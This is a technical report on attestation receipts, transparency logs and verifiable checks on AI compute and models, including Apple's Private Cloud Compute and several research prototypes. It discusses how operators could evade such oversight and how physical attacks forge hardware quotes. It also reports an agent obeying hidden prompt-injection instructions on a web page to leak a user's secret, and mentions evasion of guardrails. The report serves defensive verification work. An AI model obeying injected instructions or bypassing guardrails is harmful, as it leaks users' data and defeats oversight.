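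If the agency also requires a log proof, the auditor has to enter 77b0 in the log. The other four relying parties can see it there, ask why they never received this update, and demand the source. The auditor's signature on the entry is evidence against the auditor. A log therefore prevents anyone from secretly giving one party a different build, if that party checks the log proof and somebody else watches the log.

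The log's operator could try to get around this by keeping two trees, one with 77b0 for the agency and one without it for everybody else. Each tree would have valid signatures and grow consistently. The deception fails when two parties compare the signed roots they received for the same log size, or when an independent witness collects roots and publishes them. The five relying parties should therefore exchange roots regularly.

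A log doesn't stop a bad build that nobody inspects. If the auditor openly registered a checker with a hidden flaw, the checker's log proof would be as valid as any other. An entry is little help to an investigator if its source code has disappeared, so the log's policy should require escrow. People may still find publication itself reassuring. A user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that greater transparency made participants more comfortable, but also that they had misconceptions about it.

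### The IETF's standards for transparency logs

The IETF's working group on this subject is Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026, the IETF published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 and the format for log proofs as RFC 9942, both on the standards track. A third document, which specifies the web interface, had received approval and was waiting for final editing in October. All three documents use "receipt" to mean a log proof, so a reader moving between these standards and EAR has to check which kind of receipt is meant.

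Under RFC 9943, an issuer signs a statement about an artifact, such as a piece of software. A transparency service verifies the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a log proof. The service doesn't have to interpret the statement, which may be encrypted or contain only a hash, so the operator could log receipts about its data centre without publishing their contents.

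Registration proves that a particular issuer made a statement, but the statement may still be false. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so a relying party should refuse any statement without a log proof. The service has to log its own registration policy and give auditors enough information to repeat the checks it made under that policy.

Under RFC 9943, an issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all the log proofs, so everyone doesn't have to trust the same log. Two governments that distrust each other could each run a log and require proofs from both, so neither could hide a checker from the other by controlling a single log.

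Log proofs may have to last for years, and signing keys change in that time. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) recommends that a service keep its retired public keys available for as long as anyone may need them. If the service has to abandon a key early, for example after a suspected theft, a relying party can request a new proof for the same entry at the same position, signed with a current key.

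### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a system of this kind for consumers. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. In June 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out how a device decides which servers may read a request:

1. Apple enters the measurements of all code for a release in an append-only log.
2. Each server attests to the code it is running.
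3. The device encrypts the request's key only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

The servers run only code that Apple has signed and the hardware has measured, and they can't load anything else later. This prevents a measured interpreter from running an unmeasured script.

Apple promised to publish the software images of every production release. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) announced tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also offered up to $1 million for a successful attack, and up to $100,000 for making a server run unattested code.

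Outsiders can't trace every logged measurement back to source code, because Apple publishes source for only some components. They can confirm that a published binary matches its logged measurement and then examine the binary, which is slower than reading source. Apple can also take up to 90 days to publish a release's image after logging it, so a bad release could handle requests for almost three months before any outside researcher could examine it, although the log would preserve the evidence.

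Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system was extended in mid-2026 to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple now also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system, so a server with eight spare accelerators from a warehouse would have to appear in it. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation has at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's hardware shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

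Apple still decides which releases its devices accept. Users may be content with that, since they have already chosen an Apple device. The equivalent in the invented data centre would be letting the operator approve the checker and relying on the other parties to notice a bad one in the log. However, an independent observer monitors the inspection of new PCC hardware, and Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it prepares the servers, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

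### Withdrawing version 1 of the checker

Suppose somebody discovers after six months that version 1 of the auditor's checker, with hash 3a84, reads only the first 1,000 entries of each server's log. The old receipts still have valid signatures and accurately record version 1's results, but those results may be wrong for servers whose logs had more than 1,000 entries.

| Flaw in version 1 | Old receipts that still support their result |
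|---|---|
| It stops after 1,000 entries | every "false", and every "true" based on logs with no more than 1,000 entries |
| A specially written log entry can make it return any result | none, until someone checks the evidence again |
| It can copy the node's signing key | at most those that a relying party or a log received before anyone could have used the flaw |

With the first flaw, a "false" receipt stands because the checker did find an unapproved model in the part it read, but a "true" receipt for a busy night may be wrong. If the operator has kept the night's evidence, the node can run version 2 on it and issue a new receipt. The new receipt should have the same evidence hash as the old one, which shows that the operator hasn't changed the records. If the operator has deleted the evidence, nobody can check whether the claim was true. The parties' agreement should therefore state how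 long the operator must keep the evidence, perhaps in escrow.

The third flaw is the worst, because a thief could sign receipts that name any checker, including version 2, and give them any date. The date in a receipt is then worthless as evidence, but the time when an independent log registered the receipt is still reliable.

#### Taking back a hash

Nobody can delete version 1 from an append-only log, so the auditor replaces the earlier endorsement by registering a new statement about the same checker. The regulator removes 3a84 from the hashes it accepts in new receipts but keeps a record of it to interpret old receipts.

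The old log proof for version 1 still verifies, because it shows only that the auditor once registered the endorsement. An operator who wants to keep the flaw could continue running version 1 and attach this proof to every receipt. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe two remedies. The endorsement can expire unless the auditor renews it, or the log can issue a proof that the endorsement was still the latest in its series at a recent time. If the regulator requires such a proof from the past day, the operator can hide the withdrawal for at most a day.

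The host may control the node's clock, so the regulator should use its own nonce or the log's registration time, not the receipt's date, to decide whether the receipt came before the withdrawal.

#### Adding version 2

Letting the auditor add checkers alone would be quick, but anyone who stole the auditor's key could add one too. Requiring all five relying parties to approve each new checker would be safer, but any one of them could block an urgent fix. In the prototype by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, members of a consortium vote on changes to the log's security policies, and a similar vote could decide on new checkers.

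They also describe a faster method for updates. The provider registers build instructions for a new version in advance and specifies which TEE may carry them out. After a security fix, the cloud company can start the build itself, and the log accepts the result only if the TEE followed the instructions. Whoever can release new source code then effectively decides what the log accepts, so the auditor might use this method for the node's operating system but not for the checker's rules.

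Each relying party keeps its own list of accepted versions, so it can withdraw one without a vote. The foreign agency can stop accepting version 1 as soon as it hears of the flaw, even if the insurer keeps accepting it for another week. To avoid a period with no acceptable receipts, the node can run both versions on the same evidence and sign a receipt for each until every party has switched.

### What a chain of receipts exposes

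Each receipt contains the hash of the previous one. Suppose the node has signed receipts R1 to R5, and the operator wants to hide that R4 has the result "false".

| What the operator does | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|
| Leaves out R4 | the hash in R5 doesn't match R3 |
| Puts R5 before R4 | the hash in R5 doesn't match R3, and the hash in R4 doesn't match R5 |
| Changes the result in R4 | the signature on R4 fails, and R5 no longer matches it |
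| Sends only R1 to R3 | no error |
| Stops the node before it signs R4 | no error, because the next receipt follows R3 correctly |

R1 to R3 form a valid chain even if later receipts are missing. To check for later receipts, the regulator can send the node a nonce and ask for a signed statement of its latest receipt. The operator could block the request, but the regulator would notice that no reply came. If the node issues receipts on a fixed schedule, the regulator can also count them to see whether any are missing.

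A result that the node never signed leaves no gap in the chain of receipts. The operator could therefore wait until the checker had found the unapproved model, then switch off the machine before the node signed the result. As a precaution, the node could sign and publish an opening entry, with the hash of the evidence, before it starts the checker. An opening entry without a result would then show that somebody or something had interrupted the check. A chain of receipts still cannot reveal a model that the operator ran if the evidence contains no record of it.

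#### Joining two keys

The node keeps its signing key only in memory, so a restart gives it a new one. Lucid's Assurance Node uses linked receipts, in a format that continues the chain. According to Lucid's product documentation, each result contains its own hash, the hashes of the earlier results it depends on, and a counter of its depth in the chain. Because a result can list several hashes, it can depend on results from different stages.

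After a restart, the first new result refers to the last hash of the old chain. It is signed with the new key and comes with a new quote for that key. Lucid calls this a chain splice, and its verification service checks the quotes on both sides of the splice as well as the signatures, hashes and counters.

The restarted node has lost its memory, so it has to get the last hash from somewhere else. If it reads the hash from the host's disk, the operator can restore an old copy that ends at R3. The new chain will then continue from R3 without R4 and R5. A regulator that holds R4 would see two different receipts following R3, but one that never received R4 would see nothing wrong. The node should therefore get the last hash from a log outside the operator's control. For a planned restart, the old node can also sign a closing receipt that names the new node's public key.

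An individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes that anyone who restores a system from a saved state register a signed statement about the recovery in a SCITT log. The statement can include attestation results. The statements about one system form a chain that outsiders can check.

Lucid keeps its signing key in a WebAssembly sandbox with no access to files or the network. According to its documentation, an attacker who took over the surrounding service couldn't extract the key, alter earlier evidence or reset the counter. But the attacker might be able to get the sandbox to sign false claims, so a correct chain wouldn't prove that new entries were true.

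### How much it costs to keep every receipt

A node can also lose receipts by accident. Operating systems normally hold writes in memory before putting them on disk, and a power cut in between erases them. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the overhead of waiting until the data is safely stored. His prototype applies a simple policy to AI requests, writes a record of each decision and returns a signed receipt. One field shows whether the record had reached storage when the prototype signed the receipt.

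Beshane ran 720 tests on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. These are the results with four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| What the prototype did before answering | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the policy only | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Also wrote and signed a record, without waiting for storage | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Waited until the record's data was in storage | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
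| Waited for the data and the file's other details | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for storage made each request about 113 times slower than signing without waiting. Adding workers didn't increase throughput, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. It handled about 243 requests per second with one, four or eight workers, while the median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds to 16 and then 32.

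Sixteen milliseconds is no problem for a central node that signs a receipt every ten minutes. It might be too long for a service that signs a receipt for every answer from a language model, if the service handles thousands of requests per second. Writing several records to storage together would probably help, but the prototype doesn't do this.

A separate program groups the stored records into Merkle trees, signs each root and links it to the previous one. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. An auditor could then check in about 4 microseconds that a record was in the tree, and verify the signature in another 26 microseconds.

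After a crash, the prototype discards an unfinished last record, but it does not start if an earlier record is damaged or missing. It read and checked 100,000 records in just under a second. These checks protect against accidents better than against the operator. Beshane's threat model excludes an attacker who replaces the whole log with an older valid copy. Beshane also notes that someone with the signing key could omit records or show different histories to different people unless those people compare them. The prototype has no way to replace a signing key.

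The figures depend on one computer's storage and a single test policy. More importantly for the central node, Beshane assumes the storage does what it reports. The node's host controls the node's disk and could confirm a write it never made. The node should therefore treat a receipt as safely stored only after an outside log has returned a log proof for it.

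## What the prototypes built and measured

Researchers have built several systems that use attestation to certify a claim about an AI model, such as that it achieved a certain benchmark score or that a chatbot's reply passed through a safety filter. Each system includes some parts of the central node's design, and their measurements give a first idea of how much overhead the full design might add.

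### Scoring a model that the auditor never sees

*Attestable Audits* certifies the score that a model, identified by its hash, got on a specific test. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the auditor keeps the test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for virtual machines, so both parties and anyone relying on the certificate have to trust Amazon.

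The protocol has three steps, each in a new enclave:

1. To prepare the model, an enclave generates a key pair and publishes an attestation of its own image and public key. The developer checks this, encrypts the model for that key and uploads it. The enclave quantizes the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and the smaller model. A developer that doesn't need a smaller model can skip this step.
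2. For the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted audit code and questions. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, gets a single overall score and publishes it with an attestation in a transparency log.
3. When users want to talk to the model, an enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. It shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score.

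A user who gets a harmful reply in step 3 therefore has signed evidence that an audited model produced it, and can show this to a regulator.

The paper's text and pseudocode differ on step 2. The text describes an attestation that binds the model, the audit code, the questions and the score. In the pseudocode, the enclave requests an attestation over only two hashes, one of the model and one of the code and questions together, and publishes the score separately. This may be a slip in the pseudocode, but if someone built the system that way, whoever carried the messages to the log could put a score of 90% next to a genuine attestation from a run that scored 50%. Adding the score to the signed data would prevent this.

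When one hash covers both the code and the questions, it changes if the auditor replaces ten questions, and an outsider can't tell whether the code changed too. The central node's receipt avoids this by hashing the checker and its evidence separately. Users can't inspect the secret questions, so they rely on the regulator, which agrees on the code and questions with the auditor beforehand.

#### The benchmark figures

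The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model quantized to 4 bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice questions, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for toxic replies. The researchers repeated the tests without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, on a machine of the same price, and on an Nvidia L40S GPU with the model at 16 bits.

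| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

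The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same four cores without one. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because it needed a machine twice the size. Using a processor instead of a GPU causes a much larger slowdown. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with four unprotected cores ($2.61 against $0.12). The researchers expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. That now looks pessimistic, because the later tests on Blackwell GPUs found losses of a few per cent for a well-configured model server.

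Attested scores can also be noisy. The first three columns come from the same quantized model, yet its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. The paper attributes such differences to random sampling, although it also lists a fixed random seed. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could produce this range. If the regulator had set a pass mark of 50%, this model would have passed twice and failed once, even though the program was correct each time. A developer might want to repeat the audit until the model passed. The auditor has to upload the questions to every new enclave, so it can at least count the attempts.

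The statement from step 1 proves that the smaller, quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The paper treats an audit of the smaller model as a valid approximation of auditing the full one. The toxicity results support this, with 12 toxic replies out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU. The accuracy results support it less well, since the GPU version scored 7.5 points higher, though it also used a different context size.

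The prototype did not attest a GPU. The published protocols omit replay prevention and key rotation, and the timings exclude copying the model into the enclave, which took up to two minutes. The researchers suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This would strengthen the evidence for the score but weaken secrecy, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose the weights and the questions.

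### Certifying how a model was made

A model card is a short public document in which a developer describes a model's training, accuracy and limitations. Readers normally have to take the developer's word for it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, produce attestations for individual entries in such a card. Their system covers four kinds of claim:

- how an attribute, such as sex, is distributed in the training data
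- that a model came from particular data and training settings
- a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set
- that an output came from a particular model and input

For each kind of claim, a Python program runs in an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave's measurement, MRENCLAVE, covers the program and all the libraries it uses. The program hashes its inputs while reading them, does the calculation, and puts a hash of the result into the quote.

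For each code hash, the verifier keeps a template listing the claims that code may produce. If the program for measuring accuracy produced a claim about the training data, the verifier would reject it, even with a valid quote. A central node with several checkers needs the same rule, so the regulator should list 3a84 as accepted only for the claim about which models ran.

A reader can also link attestations about the same model, because each one contains the model's hash. If one attestation shows that a model scored 81% on a test set, and another shows that the same model gave a particular answer, the reader knows the answer came from a model with that score. To know whether the score means anything, the reader also needs someone trustworthy to vouch for the test set.

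Duddu and colleagues tested small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters, and all of them ran on a processor without a GPU. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, gives the overhead as 0.36% to 2.05% for claims about data, and at most 0.35% for training and evaluation. These figures compare Laminator with the same work in an enclave without attestation, so they exclude any overhead from the enclave itself. The relative overhead is much higher for single predictions, because each prediction takes so little time. The alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, is still far slower, and Asokan cites about 13 minutes to prove one answer from a language model.

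#### Adding a GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models. Its prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H100. The report data in the Intel quote covers the name of the operation, the requester's challenge, hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the GPU's attestation token. Of the prototypes in this section, this one comes closest to combining a claim with evidence about the accelerator that did the work.

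Large training datasets caused a problem. They often don't fit in the VM's memory, so the program reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls. The program can't hash the dataset once at the start, because the host could change it afterwards. It can't chain the hashes as a TPM does either, because the result would depend on the order. The prototype instead multiplies the hashes of the records:

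`MSH = h(d1 || 1) × h(d2 || 2) × ... × h(dn || n)`

The multiplication takes place in a large finite field, so the result keeps a fixed size. Suppose three records have the hashes 4, 6 and 9, and the program keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Multiplying the hashes in any order gives 14. If the host changes the last record so that its hash is 10, the result becomes 38. Each hash also includes the record's position, so the host can't return record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

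This method is slow for simple work on a large dataset. Calculating how an attribute was distributed in BookCorpus, a collection of books, took 332 minutes without attestation and 577 minutes with it, or 74% longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues report 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the total time with attestation. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough and took three seconds.

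The overhead matters less when the GPU has more work. For data on disk, Asokan reports an overhead of 5.66% for training, about 1% for fine-tuning and up to 10.11% for evaluation. Training used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, while the other tests used models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Producing the quote and the GPU's token took about a second. The baseline was again a confidential VM, so an operator would have to add the overhead of confidential mode to these figures.

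Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked a mathematical model of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, including swapping the GPU.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI agent receives, says or does. A developer could advertise a well-known guardrail and leave it switched off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way to attach evidence to each reply that the guardrail ran. The enclave's measurement covers the guardrail and a wrapper through which all the agent's messages pass. The developer then loads the agent as secret data, so its instructions stay private. For every reply, the enclave provides a signed document containing its measurement and a hash of the prompt and the reply.

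The researchers built this on Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which detects unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts through web searches. To test verification, they changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in 100 more. Verification correctly failed every time.

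Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer inside an enclave than outside one. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and users needed 5 milliseconds to verify it. The enclave also needed a larger machine, mainly because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole system in memory. That machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, 19 cents instead of about one cent.

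A valid proof is little evidence of safety if the guardrail is weak. In the tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so the rest could have come with a valid proof. The guardrail is also public, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. The paper's remedy is to let developers load only prompts, not executable code.

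GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard also ran on outside services, so the measurement didn't cover their weights. Running the guardrail model inside the enclave could allow the measurement to cover its weights, but the enclave would need more computing power.

### Leaving the GPU check to a measured service

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that certifies a record of what left a machine. An agent in a confidential VM often has to send information out, for example to search the web. CORDE lets the agent do this only after it has logged the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user can read the log later. If the system works as intended, a complete log shows every disclosure of that user's data.

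The agent and the language model run in one AMD confidential VM with an H100, and the log runs in other confidential VMs. Before sending anything, the agent waits for a signed confirmation from the log. Users verify that the agent's VM writes to a log with a particular public key, then use that key to check the records they retrieve. This stops the provider from writing to one log and showing users another.

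Users receive no evidence from the GPU. The VM's attested configuration includes a program that checks the GPU's report, and the model server starts only if the report passes. The attested image also contains hashes of the model's files, and a loader checks the weights against these hashes before loading them. A user who accepts the VM's measurements therefore delegates both checks to the service.

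This would suit the hospital, which could verify one AMD report and ignore Nvidia's certificates and manifests. But the hospital would also accept whatever GPU policy the image's builder had chosen. Shiina and colleagues describe the GPU check as a condition for starting, so revoking an Nvidia certificate later might not affect a server that was already running. With PAL\*M, the verifier receives the GPU's token and can apply its own rules, but it has to be able to interpret the token.

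Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated shopping and music services. The average task took 154.34 seconds, compared with 153.66 without the log, an increase of 0.44%. The comparison system also ran in a confidential VM, so this increase measures only the time added by logging. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, and a log on three nodes could accept about 880 entries per second. All 13,402 tool requests matched an entry in the log.

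CORDE records leaks but doesn't prevent them. In a demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its reply mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the request with the secret in it. Shiina and colleagues used automated analysis to check that the agent's code can't send data without logging it, but that guarantee also depends on the model server and several other components, which users have to trust because the analysis didn't check them.

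### When the checker is a language model

The auditor's checker in the invented data centre compares model hashes, so a programmer can read it and predict its result. A regulator may have questions that are hard to express as a comparison, such as whether a company's code does what its safety report describes. Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing is meant to answer such questions by having a language model examine somebody's private files.

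Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, which he treated as private. The party that wanted the audit ran a second language model, which broke each of five large questions into smaller ones. The auditing model could answer these only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers carry at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most

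`40 × log2(4) = 80 bits`

through the answers, which is too little to extract a 256-bit key. Several sessions could reveal more.

Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, and the language model accounted for at least 96% of that time. Rowstron's processor didn't support the necessary AMD feature, so he emulated the TEE and its attestation. The auditing model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers. The experiment therefore tested the model's judgement but did not measure the overhead of real attestation.

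If the model ran inside a real TEE, a code hash could cover its weights as well as the prompts and the auditing program. The relying party would then know which checker gave the answer, but not whether the answer was right or whether the checker would give the same answer again.

#### Was the answer right?

Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from that code. With the correct papers, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and Rowstron judged the five exceptions to be reasonable. He then gave the system the wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were "no". The system also detected that the code for Agentic Witnessing itself lacked query limits described in a draft of his paper. These results suggest that a language model can identify a large mismatch between a description and a program.

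It did less well with a project called StreamBox. It correctly found that the code didn't implement the paper, but also answered that the code seemed complete and tested. Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, found only empty skeletons.

Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers. The other 94 may not all be right, because the tool used the same family of models as the first system and had access to that system's verdicts. Rowstron didn't check every statement by hand.

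#### Would it give the same answer again?

The other three questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of them depends on the paper, so the answers should have stayed the same when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. But 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which fits only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers.

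He considers the changed answers borderline cases, but eight of the 18 concerned cryptography, where one would expect the code to settle the answer. The answer changed from "no" to "yes" for one project and from "yes" to "no" for another. An operator who could repeat an audit and show only the best result would have a good chance of improving on the first, so the relying party should ask for every receipt in the chain.

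An auditor can make a language model much more repeatable. Shiina and colleagues set their model to always choose the most likely token, and stopped other users' requests from affecting the arithmetic. They ran the 723 tasks once with the log and once without it, and every model request, tool call and final response matched. But the agent succeeded at only 96 of the 723 tasks in each run.

#### Scoring grant applications

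Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design for another language model that judges documents. A funding agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't write for the model, but has to be able to show an appeal board which rules it used. For each application, the TEE would sign a bundle containing:

- hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output
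- a measurement that covers the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template
- the output itself and a timestamp from a trusted authority

The agency would publish the approved measurements in a transparency log beforehand, and a human panel would make the final decision.

Applicants might hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata. A program therefore strips out invisible content before the evaluation and lists anything suspicious in the bundle, though it might miss some hidden instructions. This program runs outside the TEE, so a dishonest employee could alter an application at that point. The appeal board could detect this by cleaning the original file again and comparing hashes, if the program always produces the same text from the same file.

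Bicakci hasn't built the system, and warns that its overhead needs measuring. He also lists what a valid bundle would not establish, including whether the model is biased and whether the scoring rules are good. Even if the rules favoured a certain style of writing, the bundle would still prove that the agency had applied them consistently.

### How the systems compare

The overheads in this table have different baselines, so they don't rank the systems by speed.

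| System | What the signed output binds | GPU attested? | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | model, audit code with questions, and the score according to the paper's text | no | 2.2 times the cost of the same cores without an enclave |
| Laminator | measuring program, inputs, result | no | up to 2.05% over an enclave, except for single predictions |
| PAL\*M | measuring program, operation, challenge, inputs, outputs, GPU token | yes, and the verifier sees the evidence | under 11% for common operations, over a confidential VM |
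| Proof-of-Guardrail | guardrail and wrapper, prompt, reply | no | 25% to 38% more time than without an enclave |
| Agentic Witnessing | auditing program, files, questions, answers | no, and the TEE was emulated | none reported |
| Grant evaluation design | application, model, scoring rules, output | not covered | not built |
| CORDE | contents, recipient and reason for each disclosure | yes, by the measured service | 0.44% over a confidential VM without the log |

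In every system except CORDE, the program that does the work also reports on it. CORDE's log runs separately, but it stores records without checking whether claims are true. None of the prototypes used more than one GPU.

### What nobody has measured together

The full design needs evidence from many devices on several servers, a central node that appraises it, and a receipt that names a separately loaded checker. No published prototype appears to have measured all three together. TrustMee has no component for GPU evidence, and Lucid doesn't appear to have published results from its testbed.

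Taken together, the separate measurements suggest that speed won't be the main obstacle. A quote and a GPU token take about a second, appraising a processor's evidence adds milliseconds, and a log entry takes about 43 milliseconds. Even if the node handled its twenty attesters one after another, a round would probably take well under a minute. These figures come from different machines, though, and the largest delays might be in steps that nobody timed, such as waiting for a maker's revocation service.

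It is harder to estimate how often an honest data centre would fail. Suppose each device passes a check 99.9% of the time, and the failures are independent accidents, such as a timeout or a missing manifest. All twenty devices then pass a round with a probability of

`0.999^20 = 98%`

A night with 72 rounds involves 1,440 checks, and the probability that every one succeeds is 24%, so about three nights in four would include at least one false alarm. The node could retry a failed check, but each retry also gives a dishonest operator more time to restore the approved software. To choose a sensible number of retries, the auditor would need failure rates from real servers running for weeks, and the results reported for these prototypes include none.

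## Receipts when the hardware's owner may cheat

The operator of the invented data centre owns the building, the servers and possibly the machine that runs the central node. A receipt depends on keys that chip makers certified and that are stored in those machines, so the foreign agency in particular has to consider what a dishonest operator, or the operator's government, could do to the hardware.

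### Four assumptions about the hardware

A relying party that accepts a receipt makes four assumptions, whatever code the node runs:

1. The chip makers are honest.
2. Nobody has stolen a signing key.
3. Nobody has tampered with the machines.
4. The operator has declared all of its hardware.

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA decide which keys count as genuine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. If somebody at NVIDIA did this, the node would run the auditor's checker correctly on evidence from accelerators that don't exist. If somebody at the maker of the node's processor did it, the node itself might not exist. They could use a laptop to sign a quote containing the expected measurement M\* and then receipts containing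 the checker hash 3a84, and the regulator's checks would all pass.

A chip maker might also act under government orders. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, speculates that a national security letter could force a chip maker to disclose the keys of particular machines. The US government uses these letters to demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and it issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

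Even if the makers are honest, somebody may extract the key from a single chip, as researchers did with software alone on AMD's Milan processors. A thief can use the key from server B's processor to forge the quote from server B's confidential VM, or the key from the node's processor to forge receipts. A policy that lists the permitted chips rejects keys from any other chip, but the operator owns the listed chips and could extract their keys. Forged receipts pass verification until the maker discovers the theft and revokes the certificate. Older receipts can still be trusted only if an independent log registered them before the theft.

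Physical tampering can steal a key or make a genuine chip sign a false report. In the second case, the key never leaves the chip, and the maker may have no reason to revoke it.

Undeclared hardware doesn't make the receipt false. Suppose the operator also runs a third server, C, in a rented warehouse. The receipt is still accurate if only the approved model ran on A1 to A8 and B1 to B8, but the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the operator ran nothing else.

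### What researchers did with physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to obtain secret keys, including attestation keys, from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

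The attack also undermines GPU reports, because NVIDIA's design relies on a confidential VM to establish trust in the GPU, and the attacker can forge that VM's quote. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could run AI workloads with no TEE protection. The operator in the example could therefore have sixteen genuine GPU reports and quotes from VMs that never ran the approved image.

In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google demonstrated a further attack, which changed the launch measurement of a VM on an up-to-date Intel TDX system. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that a VM under the attacker's control could then pass as one that had started in a trusted state. The attack requires equipment costing less than $200, as well as control of the server's software and brief physical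 access, both of which an operator has every day.

This is in some ways worse for a receipt than a stolen key, because the false quote comes from the real, listed processor with its real key. Neither a list of permitted chips nor a check for revoked certificates would catch it. If the operator did this to the node's own machine, the quote could contain M\* while a different loader signed the receipts.

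### What the makers say is out of scope

Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such attacks. Intel (2025) states that, against an attacker with physical capabilities, its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. It therefore didn't plan to add two earlier attacks to the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newer research doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

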